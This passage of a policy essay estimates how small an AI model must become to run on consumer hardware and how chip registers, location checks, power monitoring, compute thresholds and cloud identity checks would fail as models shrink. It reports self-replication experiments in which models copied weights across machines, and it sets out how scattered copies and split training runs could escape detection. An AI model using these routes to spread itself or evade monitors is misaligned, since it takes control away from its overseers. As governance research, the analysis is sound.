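The accuracy that local models deliver per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips 1.7. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same 32-billion-parameter model on an Apple laptop chip and on Nvidia's B200, with each chip serving one user at a time, the B200's accuracy per watt was only 1.5 times higher. Data centres process requests in large batches, so their real advantage per token is much bigger.

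The 88.7% figure covers only questions that take a single reply. Saad-Falcon and colleagues excluded tasks that involve long documents, long plans or agents using software tools, and they note that local models score up to 45 percentage points below frontier models on such tasks. An AI system would need to handle these tasks to act on its own.

In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter Google model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory. Stored at 4 bits, the model took up 768 MB, and it wrote 13 tokens a second. It followed plain instructions and correctly turned "about a third" into a brightness of 33. Saxton also gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for any others, but when he asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, it wrote a command to switch it on. The four-billion-parameter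 version might have done better, but it needed 3.6 GB and the computer had only 3 GB to spare. The test covered only six prompts in one evening.

### Dividing a model by layers

A language model is a stack of layers, so an operator can split it across several machines by giving each one a consecutive block of layers. The first machine runs a token through its block and sends the result to the second, which does the same, and so on through the last block. Each machine stores only the weights and key-value cache for its own layers.

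Once the weights are in place, they never move. The machines send each other activations, the list of numbers that represents the token after the latest layer. In Llama 3 70B, this list has 8,192 numbers and takes up 16 KB at 16 bits each. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second can send that in 7 milliseconds.

Even a tiny message takes time to cross a continent, however, and the next token can't start until the last one is finished. For a single stream of text,

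seconds per token = network delay around the whole loop + computing time on all the machines

If each message takes 25 milliseconds to arrive, dividing a model between layers across six machines adds 0.15 seconds per token. Chips inside a server instead share every layer and exchange results about four times per layer. Over the internet, that method would need 320 exchanges per token for Llama 3 70B and add eight seconds. Systems that work over the internet therefore divide models between layers.

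Petals, a system that researchers released in 2022, split models across volunteers' graphics cards. It ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token a second. The GitHub user leyten describes a much faster successor in *Shard*. In June 2026 it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, on six workstation cards in different parts of the United States. Each card held 13 of the model's 78 layers, and a seventh machine ran a small draft model. Round trips between the machines took 22 to 75 milliseconds. These are the speeds leyten reports after each change to the software.

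| Change | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| One token for each trip through the machines | 1.87 |
| The small model drafts several tokens, and GLM-5.2 checks them in one trip | 1.99 |
| The last machine replies directly to the first instead of passing the result back down the line | 2.94 |
| New drafts set off before the results for earlier ones arrive | 16.6 |
| The draft model runs faster | about 30 |

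Drafting matters far more here than in a data centre because each trip across the network is slow. Once several drafts were travelling at the same time, the network took up only about 5% of each loop's time. Distance can still matter. In another test, three RTX 4090 gaming cards in different states ran a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model, and moving the coordinating machine closer to them raised the speed from 29 tokens a second to about 40.

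All these figures come from the developer. The software also can't yet connect through ordinary home routers without an open port, so a large group of volunteers could not start using it without extra setup.

Machines in the same room avoid most of the delay. On Nvidia's developer forum, *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* describes four desktop computers, each with 128 GB of memory, running a 365 GB version of GLM-5.2 at 6.3 tokens a second. In *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, another user reached 20 to 22 tokens a second after pruning about 15% of the model and turning on its built-in drafting. That user had tried only a few prompts and did not know how much the pruning had weakened the model.

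### How long a chain can get

Six machines are manageable, but an early AGI might need many more. At 4 bits per parameter, the 10-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of about 160 RTX 5090s. With a 25-millisecond delay between neighbouring machines, each pass through the chain would take four seconds, not counting computing time.

Drafting tokens ahead could not hide a four-second delay. To write 30 tokens a second, the draft model would have to be 120 tokens ahead of the last confirmed one, and one wrong guess invalidates every token after it. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right, all 120 are right about three times in a million. On average, the model would get about ten tokens further before a mistake added another four-second delay, which limits one stream to about 2.5 tokens a second. The system could still process many streams at once, so its total output might be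 respectable, but each agent would be slow.

Long chains also break easily, because losing any one machine stops the whole chain. If each machine is available 99% of the time, a chain of six works 94% of the time and a chain of 160 only 20%. The operator would need spare machines that already hold the same layers.

Shrinking the model would make the chain faster and more reliable. An eightfold reduction, the amount needed to fit this model on a server with eight H100s, would also cut the chain to 20 gaming cards. The limit for one stream would rise to about 20 tokens a second, and the chain would work 82% of the time. Self-optimisation could therefore make scattered hardware useful well before the model fitted on a single home computer.

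### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic tested much weaker machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, its 12 October 2026 report by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, examines whether AI models could soon run and copy themselves on cheap consumer devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the results in detail.

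The researchers bought fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory for about $55 each. Together, the boxes ran Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

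The boxes shared a local network, which Tom's Hardware argues helped the result considerably, but the effect was probably smaller. At 0.39 tokens a second, each token takes 2.6 seconds. Fifteen internet delays of 50 milliseconds would add 0.75 seconds, lowering the speed to 0.30 tokens a second. Most of the time would still be spent on computing because the chips are so slow.

Other cheap hardware runs the same model much faster. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, got 5.2 tokens a second with 8-bit weights on an old server worth under $300, with no graphics card. A newsletter, *Your RTX 3090 Doesn't Send Policy Change Emails*, reports 119 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, a gaming card that sells second-hand for about $900. The fifteen boxes cost about as much, at $825, but the card is 300 times as fast. Anthropic chose the boxes because millions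 of such devices are already connected to the internet with poor security, not for their performance.

In a separate test, Anthropic examined whether models could carry out every step of copying a model from one machine to others in a simplified network. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that did so without help, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. The test machines could not hold GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. No model copied itself onto a television box. The test machines lacked ordinary protections, so Anthropic regards the success rate as an upper bound.

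GLM-5.2 would be hard to run on such boxes, even with many of them working together. The 365 GB version averages 4.7 GB per layer, more than a box's entire memory. An operator would have to split individual layers between boxes, which requires more communication between them, or quantise the model to about 2 bits and risk losing the ability that made it worth running.

Smaller models fit on home computers but are not yet capable enough. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with under 30 billion parameters could complete the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the full sequence. Anthropic projects that a model of this size could do so by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

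The 6-to-12-month lag that Epoch AI reports gives a rough check on that date. GLM-5.2 was available by June 2026, so a small model would match it between December 2026 and June 2027. The match could come somewhat sooner, because GLM-5.2 probably trailed the frontier when it came out. Anthropic's projection is therefore plausible, but it relies on a general index of ability, and the Stanford study suggests that small models are weakest at this kind of long task with software tools.

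### What a slow copy could do

Human thought runs at roughly 13 tokens a second. The fifteen boxes would take eleven days to produce as much text as a person thinks in an eight-hour working day, and about five months to write the 5 million tokens that GPT-5.2 used on FrontierMath. The RTX 3090 could write those 5 million tokens in twelve hours.

The table compares one day's output. The last two rows are theoretical maximums, calculated with the bandwidth formula for Mistral's Large 4 with 100 streams on each server. The other rows use measured speeds for a single stream.

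| Hardware | Model | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen television boxes | Gemma 4 26B | 34,000 |
| Findley's old server | Gemma 4 26B | 450,000 |
| Four desktop computers, without pruning | GLM-5.2 | 540,000 |
| Six workstation cards in different states | GLM-5.2 | 2.6 million |
| One RTX 3090 | Gemma 4 26B | 10 million |
| One server with eight B200s | Large 4 | 390 million |
| A data centre with 100,000 B200s | Large 4 | 4.9 trillion |

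A slow copy of a model could still do jobs that need little text or have no deadline. The television boxes could write a 200-word email in about twelve minutes if the model did not reason first, and they could preserve the weights for later use on better hardware. But conventional malware acts within seconds, whereas Anthropic estimates that Gemma 4 on the boxes would need 71 to 150 hours just to get inference software working on an unfamiliar machine. At the measured speed, this is 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, which an RTX 3090 could generate in 14 to 30 minutes. A defender would therefore have days to react to a model running on television boxes, but much less time if it ran on gaming computers.

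Adding more TV boxes would increase the total amount of text produced without making any one copy of the model faster. Anthropic considered a fleet as large as Kimwolf, a network of over two million hijacked devices, most of them Android TV boxes. In groups of fifteen, these devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4, and Anthropic estimates their combined capacity at about 40 H100s.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The copies would together generate 52,000 tokens a second, and by the bandwidth formula one H100 serving 100 users with the same model at 4 bits could generate up to 25,000. Two or three H100s might therefore match the fleet. But a chain that serves one stream uses only one box at a time. If each group handled fifteen streams and kept every box busy, the fleet could generate up to fifteen times as much, which brings the equivalent back to about 31 H100s.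 Two million boxes therefore amount to a few servers at most. They are a very small part of the compute overhang, much smaller than gaming computers.

A fleet of slow copies suits work that divides into many small, independent pieces, such as sending a different message to each of a million people. It is poorly suited to research, where each step depends on the one before, so adding copies does not make the sequence go faster. A data centre can do both kinds of work. Its agents can also share results over fast connections, and its owner can move chips from one job to another within minutes.

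The data centre's advantage is smaller for agents that keep a lot in memory. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 running on 24 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a limit on how long users wait for each token. The system handled about 700 requests at once (29 per chip) when each had 8,000 tokens of context, but only 25 (about one per chip) when each had 256,000. An agent with a whole project in its context may therefore need about one data-centre chip to itself, compared with leyten's six workstation cards for one stream.

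A clear advantage of scattered copies is that no single switch turns them all off. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers' image of a slow, distributed "digital slime mold" running on insecure machines. The researchers also mention that a model could instead get much better hardware by breaking into data centres or by cheating people out of money to pay for computing.

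Defenders can still remove scattered copies in bulk. When an internet provider cut off customers whose devices belonged to Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. When customers received no notice, 74% were gone. Such a clean-up would disrupt a model spread over fifteen boxes more than ordinary malware, which needs only one box. If a provider removed 5% of the boxes at random, 54% of the fifteen-box groups would lose at least one member and stop until they found a replacement.

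### Hundreds of gigabytes on the move

A model's weights must be copied to new hardware before it can run there. In May 2026, the safety group Palisade Research reported that AI models had copied weights to other computers in a deliberately vulnerable test network. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world was approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. In a reply quoted by Futurism, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said he thought sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine would be extremely conspicuous. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made the same objection about models of hundreds of gigabytes.

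The objection is strong for frontier models on monitored networks. At 16 bits, GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 TB and the 10-trillion-parameter model would take up 20 TB. Large transfers stand out less on a home connection, where one new video game can exceed 100 GB, but home connections are slow. Uploading 1.5 TB at 20 megabits a second takes a week.

People who worry about escaped models reply that quantisation can shrink the files. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 is 365 GB, which still takes nearly two days to upload at that speed. Gemma 4 26B is about 14 GB at 4 bits and takes an hour and a half. Saxton's model takes five minutes, but it is not much of a threat because it can't stick to a list of three devices.

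Tom's Hardware expects the constant messages between machines that share a model to reveal a fleet as well. For one television box, this traffic would be only a few kilobytes every two or three seconds, so the transfer of the model's weights is the more obvious sign. But a system moves its weights only once per machine, and if the network keeps no record of that transfer, there is no comparable sign to find later.

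## What hardware monitoring can detect as models shrink

A copied file of weights leaves few traces, so most plans for finding dangerous AI systems track chips instead. Inspectors can easily find a large data centre, but they have little chance of finding fifteen television boxes. Each monitoring method stops working at a different size between those extremes.

### Why chips are easier to track than models

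Sastry and colleagues consider four properties of AI chips useful to governments. The chips are hard to hide in large numbers and easy to withhold. They are also easy to count, with a known speed and memory for each type, and very few companies make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the kind most AI runs on. A government that wants to know where new AI chips go can therefore start with a few firms.

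Very large sites are also few in number. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023.

They claim much less about finished models. One copy needs so little hardware that finding every computer running it would be extremely difficult. They recommend exempting small-scale computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy. For inference, they expect chip monitoring to be useful mainly for showing who has the largest fleets.

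### Registers and location checks

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. One of the simplest is a chip register. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity, and its owners report every sale, move and disposal. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term. A register shows how many chips each owner has, but not what the chips are running. It also misses smuggled chips, and older ones unless their owners declare them.

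Location checks test whether chips are where their owners claim. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. The owner can add delay to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and answering from another machine. The method could show that a chip sold to Ireland is not in China, but not which building it is in. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could support the method.

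Both tools still work as AI software improves, but fewer chips can safely go unaccounted for. If 1,000 H100s go missing from a register, they are too few to run one copy of an AGI that needs 1,250, but enough to run 125 copies of one that needs eight.

### Power and heat

Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to conceal. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Satellites can photograph a site like that, infrared cameras can detect its heat, and the grid operator knows how much power it uses. Ansari considers this kind of coarse monitoring usable today.

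At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 64 H100s needed for one copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model draw 96 kilowatts. An eight-chip server draws 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home. Some training also draws too little power to stand out. BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model that Petals later ran on volunteers' graphics cards, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training.

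Power use doesn't distinguish AI training from other work either, because climate simulations and other scientific computing can draw power in much the same way. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

### What a running chip reveals

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic, mostly for billing and maintenance. Ansari reports that classifiers using such data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They are less useful when forbidden runs are rare, because false alarms can far outnumber the runs they catch. If one job in 1,000 were a forbidden training run, and a classifier were right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would raise about 53 false alarms for every run it caught. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers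 who disguise their work.

Classifiers can tell training from inference partly because chips in training keep exchanging adjustments to the weights, while separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. But reasoning models learn partly by generating large numbers of answers, so some of their training already looks like inference. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

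A meter on the chip could count operations directly. The H100 already has counters that do this, but they exist for debugging, and their readings pass through firmware that an owner might alter. A more secure design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block permits a set number of operations, then stops part of the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design routes all the chip's data through a separate processor in a tamper-proof case.

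Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. If the computation needed to train a model to a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will by then be 400 to 6,600 times lower than it is today. A meter designed around today's dangerous training runs would have to detect far smaller ones.

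### Checking what owners declare

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide inspectors' work into checking that an owner's declarations are true and checking that they are complete. They describe six largely independent ways to do both: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

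To check a declared job, inspectors could rerun random parts of it on computers they trust and compare the results. This is difficult because ordinary chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by using whole numbers. With it, a model split across three machines produced the same output, bit for bit, as on one machine. Inspectors could then look for an exact match instead of deciding how much difference to tolerate.

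Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and most of the methods fail for a single copy. Running one copy takes so few people that there may be nobody to interview or blow the whistle. The copy's activity could also fall within the sensors' margin of error. If power meters in a data centre with 100,000 chips were accurate to 1%, they could miss 1,000 chips, enough for fifteen copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model.

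Network taps and on-chip security features might still work, because they could keep the weights encrypted everywhere except on monitored chips. That only helps if the weights have never left those chips in readable form. The security features are also unreliable. Baker and colleagues note that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024 alone. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

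### Where to set the limit

Several proposed international agreements set numerical limits. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would monitor training from 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. It would also monitor every group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s.

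*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals, four of which give numbers. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and cap how many operations a system may perform per second. Miotti's proposal has the same training limits but lower caps on speed. The comparison also includes two existing laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 of 2025.

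| Rule | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Limit on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s), regulation above 10¹⁸ (1,000 H100s) |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s), regulation above 10¹⁷ (100 H100s) |
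| EU AI Act | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 | None | 10²⁶ FLOP | None |

A limit on computing speed slows training. At Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a cluster would need at least 116 days to reach the banned total of 10²⁷ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed would need two years to reach MIRI's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²².

Unlike a training threshold, a hardware limit can also cover inference if it is low enough. Aguirre's lower limit is too high for this, since a thousand H100s could run about 1,500 agents of a 10-trillion-parameter model. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would cover even a single copy of that model, which needs 64. But Mistral's Large 4 fits on half the hardware that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The 10-trillion-parameter model would have to shrink about fourfold to fit within MIRI's limit, which would take between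 six months and two and a half years at the rates of progress discussed earlier.

A server with eight H100s has half the speed and memory that MIRI's draft allows without registration, but one with eight newer B200s exceeds both limits. Many universities and mid-sized companies would therefore have to register even a single new server.

### Why memory needs its own limit

Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* why a limit on computing power alone is easy to exploit. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much. Rahman therefore recommends also limiting memory to 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. One sentence of the paper gives this limit as 4,000 GB, apparently by mistake. Rahman says MIRI's draft counts only computing power, but the draft now includes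 the same memory limit, so MIRI has presumably adopted the idea.

Rahman is concerned with training, but the memory limit matters even more for inference, where memory usually determines whether a model can run at all. At 4 bits per parameter, the fifty A100s could hold nearly 8 trillion parameters. With 1,280 GB, the maximum is about 2.5 trillion, before leaving room for the cache.

Rahman's version counts only high-bandwidth memory, the kind on data-centre chips, so that the rule doesn't affect companies that render films on graphics cards. But about 160 RTX 5090 gaming cards have 5.1 TB of memory, enough for the 10-trillion-parameter model, and none of it would count. The cards' combined computing power would be right at the limit of 16 H100s by the measure Byrnes uses. Their specialised matrix units are faster, so whether they exceeded the limit would depend on which speed the rule used.

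Such a limit would not cover ordinary computer memory either. The distributed run in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* used a 107-billion-parameter model that took up 427 GB, more than any of its three machines could hold. One was a laptop-class Apple computer with 69 GB, and the others had 239 and 338 GB. The model was this large only because it used 32 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, it would take up 53 GB and fit on the Apple computer alone.

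### Training in many small pieces

A developer could also avoid a limit on cluster size by splitting one training run across many clusters. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue. Because they communicate only occasionally and compress what they send, ordinary internet connections are fast enough.

Rahman simulated training runs lasting up to about two years and spread across multiple sites, each no more powerful than 16 H100s, with 100-megabit connections. Two sites with a total of $1.6 million of hardware could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, and reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

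The models would be worse than expected from those totals, because each site's limited memory forces the developer to train too small a model for too long. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one place. The simulation extrapolates a long way, since the largest published run of the kind it models used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its estimate for MIRI's threshold is therefore much more reliable than its estimate for California's.

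A memory limit would make evasion more expensive without preventing it. According to Rahman, the largest model that fits at an unregistered site would fall from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and reaching the same quality would take about five times as many sites. The cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would rise by roughly half.

Rahman thinks internet traffic monitoring is unlikely to detect these runs, since each site would need less than 40 megabits a second and could encrypt and disguise the data. Chip registers with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections look more promising, because hundreds of sites require many purchases and employees.

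These measures would be less effective against someone who only wanted to shrink an existing model. The sixteen H100s that could distil Large 4 into a model that runs on one gaming card are the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The job would use about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is above MIRI's threshold for monitoring training, but the authorities would probably learn of it only if the owner or an employee told them.

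### From 140 sites to millions

The table lists the smallest hardware that can run one copy of some model, and what might reveal that hardware. The numbers of racks and servers are upper limits, calculated as if all 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026 were in machines of the type being counted.

| Minimum hardware | How many exist | What could reveal it | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
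| Data centre above 100 megawatts | About 140 in 2023 | Satellite images, power records, inspections | None of these shows which model is running |
| Rack of 72 GB200 chips, with 13.8 TB of memory | Up to 90,000 | Chip register, location checks, a memory limit | Smuggled chips, and states that refuse inspections |
| Server with eight H100s | Up to 1.9 million | A register of every chip; cloud records if someone rents it | It is below MIRI's limit and draws only 12 kilowatts |
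| One gaming card | 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, many more cards now | Possibly the download of the weights | No register covers it, and games use the same hardware |
| Fifteen household devices | 133,000 such groups in the Kimwolf network alone | An internet provider's search for hijacked devices | Each device sends little data, and its owner may notice nothing |

If an AGI's minimum hardware fell from a large data centre to one server, monitors would have more than 10,000 times as many places to watch and weaker evidence at each one. The evidence weakens most between the rack and the server, because a rack still needs specialised power and cooling, while a server can run in an office building.

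The number of owners rises less, because large cloud companies hold most servers. These companies can monitor their own machines. Dean expects other owners to hold 14% of the world's AI hardware by the end of 2027. Fourteen percent of today's stock would still fill about 260,000 eight-chip servers.

A register could in principle cover gaming cards as well, since the same few companies make their chips. Governments would then have to track cards owned by millions of people, nearly all of whom want them for playing games. Ansari cites a similar objection, that lowering compute thresholds enough to cover miniature AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

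### Stopping the training run

Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because they would probably be unable to contain it afterwards. The definition includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could help to develop such a system, and models that someone could modify to do either.

Under Barnett's plan, which builds on MIRI's draft, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training above a threshold. They would also restrict research that could undermine the ban, such as work on better algorithms. People could still run existing models, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. But once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to find and monitor every small cluster that could run it.

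Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions along the way. Even a developer who had deleted everything could not prove it to a rival government.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two concern knowledge: more efficient algorithms, and new methods that need less training or get more from inference. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release or theft, and the release of a system that can survive and spread without human help. Barnett considers the wide distribution of chips difficult to reverse, but not nearly impossible. Governments can buy back or confiscate chips, which they can't do with knowledge of an algorithm.

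These ratings are judgements, and Barnett works for MIRI, which produced the draft agreement, but the distinction between chips and knowledge is still convincing. It also means that even a perfect chip register would only delay dangerous AI if research continued. Barnett says that controlling AI through hardware would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Byrnes thinks one card probably is enough to train an AGI, given the right algorithm. His estimate of 6 × 10²² FLOP is above the level at which MIRI would start monitoring, but far below the level at which it would ban training.

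Self-optimisation makes Barnett's plan harder to carry out. Restrictions on research rely on governments keeping track of a fairly small number of experts. An AI system that could do the research itself would be much harder to restrict, and it could make progress largely through inference. Barnett would therefore restrict AI systems that can automate research, even if they are not directly dangerous.

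### Watching the leaders instead

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computation can work indefinitely. They suggest inspectors focus on systems at or near the frontier, so that governments understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Their definition of "large-scale" would change as chips improve, because today's industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. They suggest a practical limit might even be hundreds of thousands of chips.

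Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the largest investors in computing power will usually reach dangerous abilities first. If so, small clusters matter less as long as better-equipped defenders stay ahead of them, and monitoring the largest sites would still be useful even once last year's best model can run on a gaming graphics card.

Barnett would lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, while Baker and colleagues would let it rise with the frontier. According to Ansari, experts have already recommended raising the EU AI Act's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

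The safer approach depends mainly on how quickly defenders can use the warning. By Epoch AI's estimate, they would have 6 to 12 months before a model that runs on one gaming card caught up. That could be enough time to repair much of the world's important software, but probably not enough to develop and distribute defences against a new pathogen.

Watching the largest clusters is worthwhile under either approach, because it is relatively cheap and affects few organisations. It gives governments early warning of new abilities but does not confine those abilities to those clusters. Baker and colleagues mention that the warning period could be extended by slowing the production of AI hardware and perhaps limiting expensive experiments with algorithms, though they describe this option as costly.

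### The law in late 2026

Existing laws use training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU treats a general-purpose model above its threshold as a possible systemic risk and requires the developer to assess and reduce the dangers. California requires developers of models above its threshold to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

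A 2023 US executive order went further and required reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, the level at which Aguirre would impose a ban. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. According to Ansari, neither the EU's rules nor the executive order included an independent technical check on the figures companies report.

The training thresholds in the EU and California do not measure the hardware that a finished model needs. Even if they counted inference, one stream of Large 4 running at about 13 tokens a second, roughly human thinking speed, would take over 230,000 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A smaller version may stay below the thresholds even when its training is counted. Distilling Large 4 into a 50-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP even with a trillion tokens, or 4% of the EU's threshold.

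*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, reports disagreement over whether thresholds should include computation after the main training run, such as inference. A limit on the number of parameters would correspond more closely to the memory a model needs than a limit on computation would. The review notes that several researchers prefer thresholds based on training computation because it is easier to monitor.

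The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that lets data-centre operators see where their own chips are. An owner who wanted to hide chips could leave such software off, so Barnett wants location checks that run all the time and that owners can't disable.

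Rahman reports that the Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward and protect people who report illegal chip exports. Both bills are meant to keep chips out of restricted countries, so an American company that ran a dangerous model on one legally bought server would break neither.

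## Controlling access to chips, model weights and code

Access control limits who may use AI chips, model weights and code, while monitoring shows who has the chips and roughly what they do with them. To shrink itself, an AI system would need computing time, a readable copy of its own weights, permission to change code and start training runs, and a method that works. Its owner or a government could restrict any of the four, though some restrictions would be much more burdensome than others.

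### Computing time

The simplest control is an identity check on anyone who rents a large number of chips, similar to the "know your customer" checks that banks run. The cloud company confirms who the customer is, who owns the customer's business and what the chips are for before it opens an account. Ansari considers this easy for a single company. Coordinating checks across companies is harder, because no company sees what a customer rents elsewhere.

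An AI system has no legal identity, so an effective identity check would force a person or business to open the cloud account and answer for its use. The provider could also close the account. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Amazon's cloud service, which stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But none of this affects chips that the AI system's owner has bought, or an account that the system already has permission to use.

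In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists the information companies would have to collect, including names, payment details, internet addresses and the identity of anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer. In March 2025 the AGORA database of AI rules still listed the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

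A narrower rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies based in China could not legally buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they apparently could rent them abroad. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia and nearby countries grew to serve them. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

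A chip's score in these units is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

The limit covers the total across data centres that share work, and chips already in place if their use changes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are. If a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers rented chips that train models for the restricted companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements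 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

Much of the burden falls on data-centre operators. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says they may have to find out who their customers' customers are, which existing contracts may not allow. It also advises companies to prepare for service interruptions.

The rule limits Chinese competitors but would do little to confine an AGI. With 750 H100s, a company could run 11 separate copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model, or nearly 1,200 agents that shared copies. At peak speed, the same chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's training threshold, in five months. A company based in Britain or Canada can rent any number of chips.

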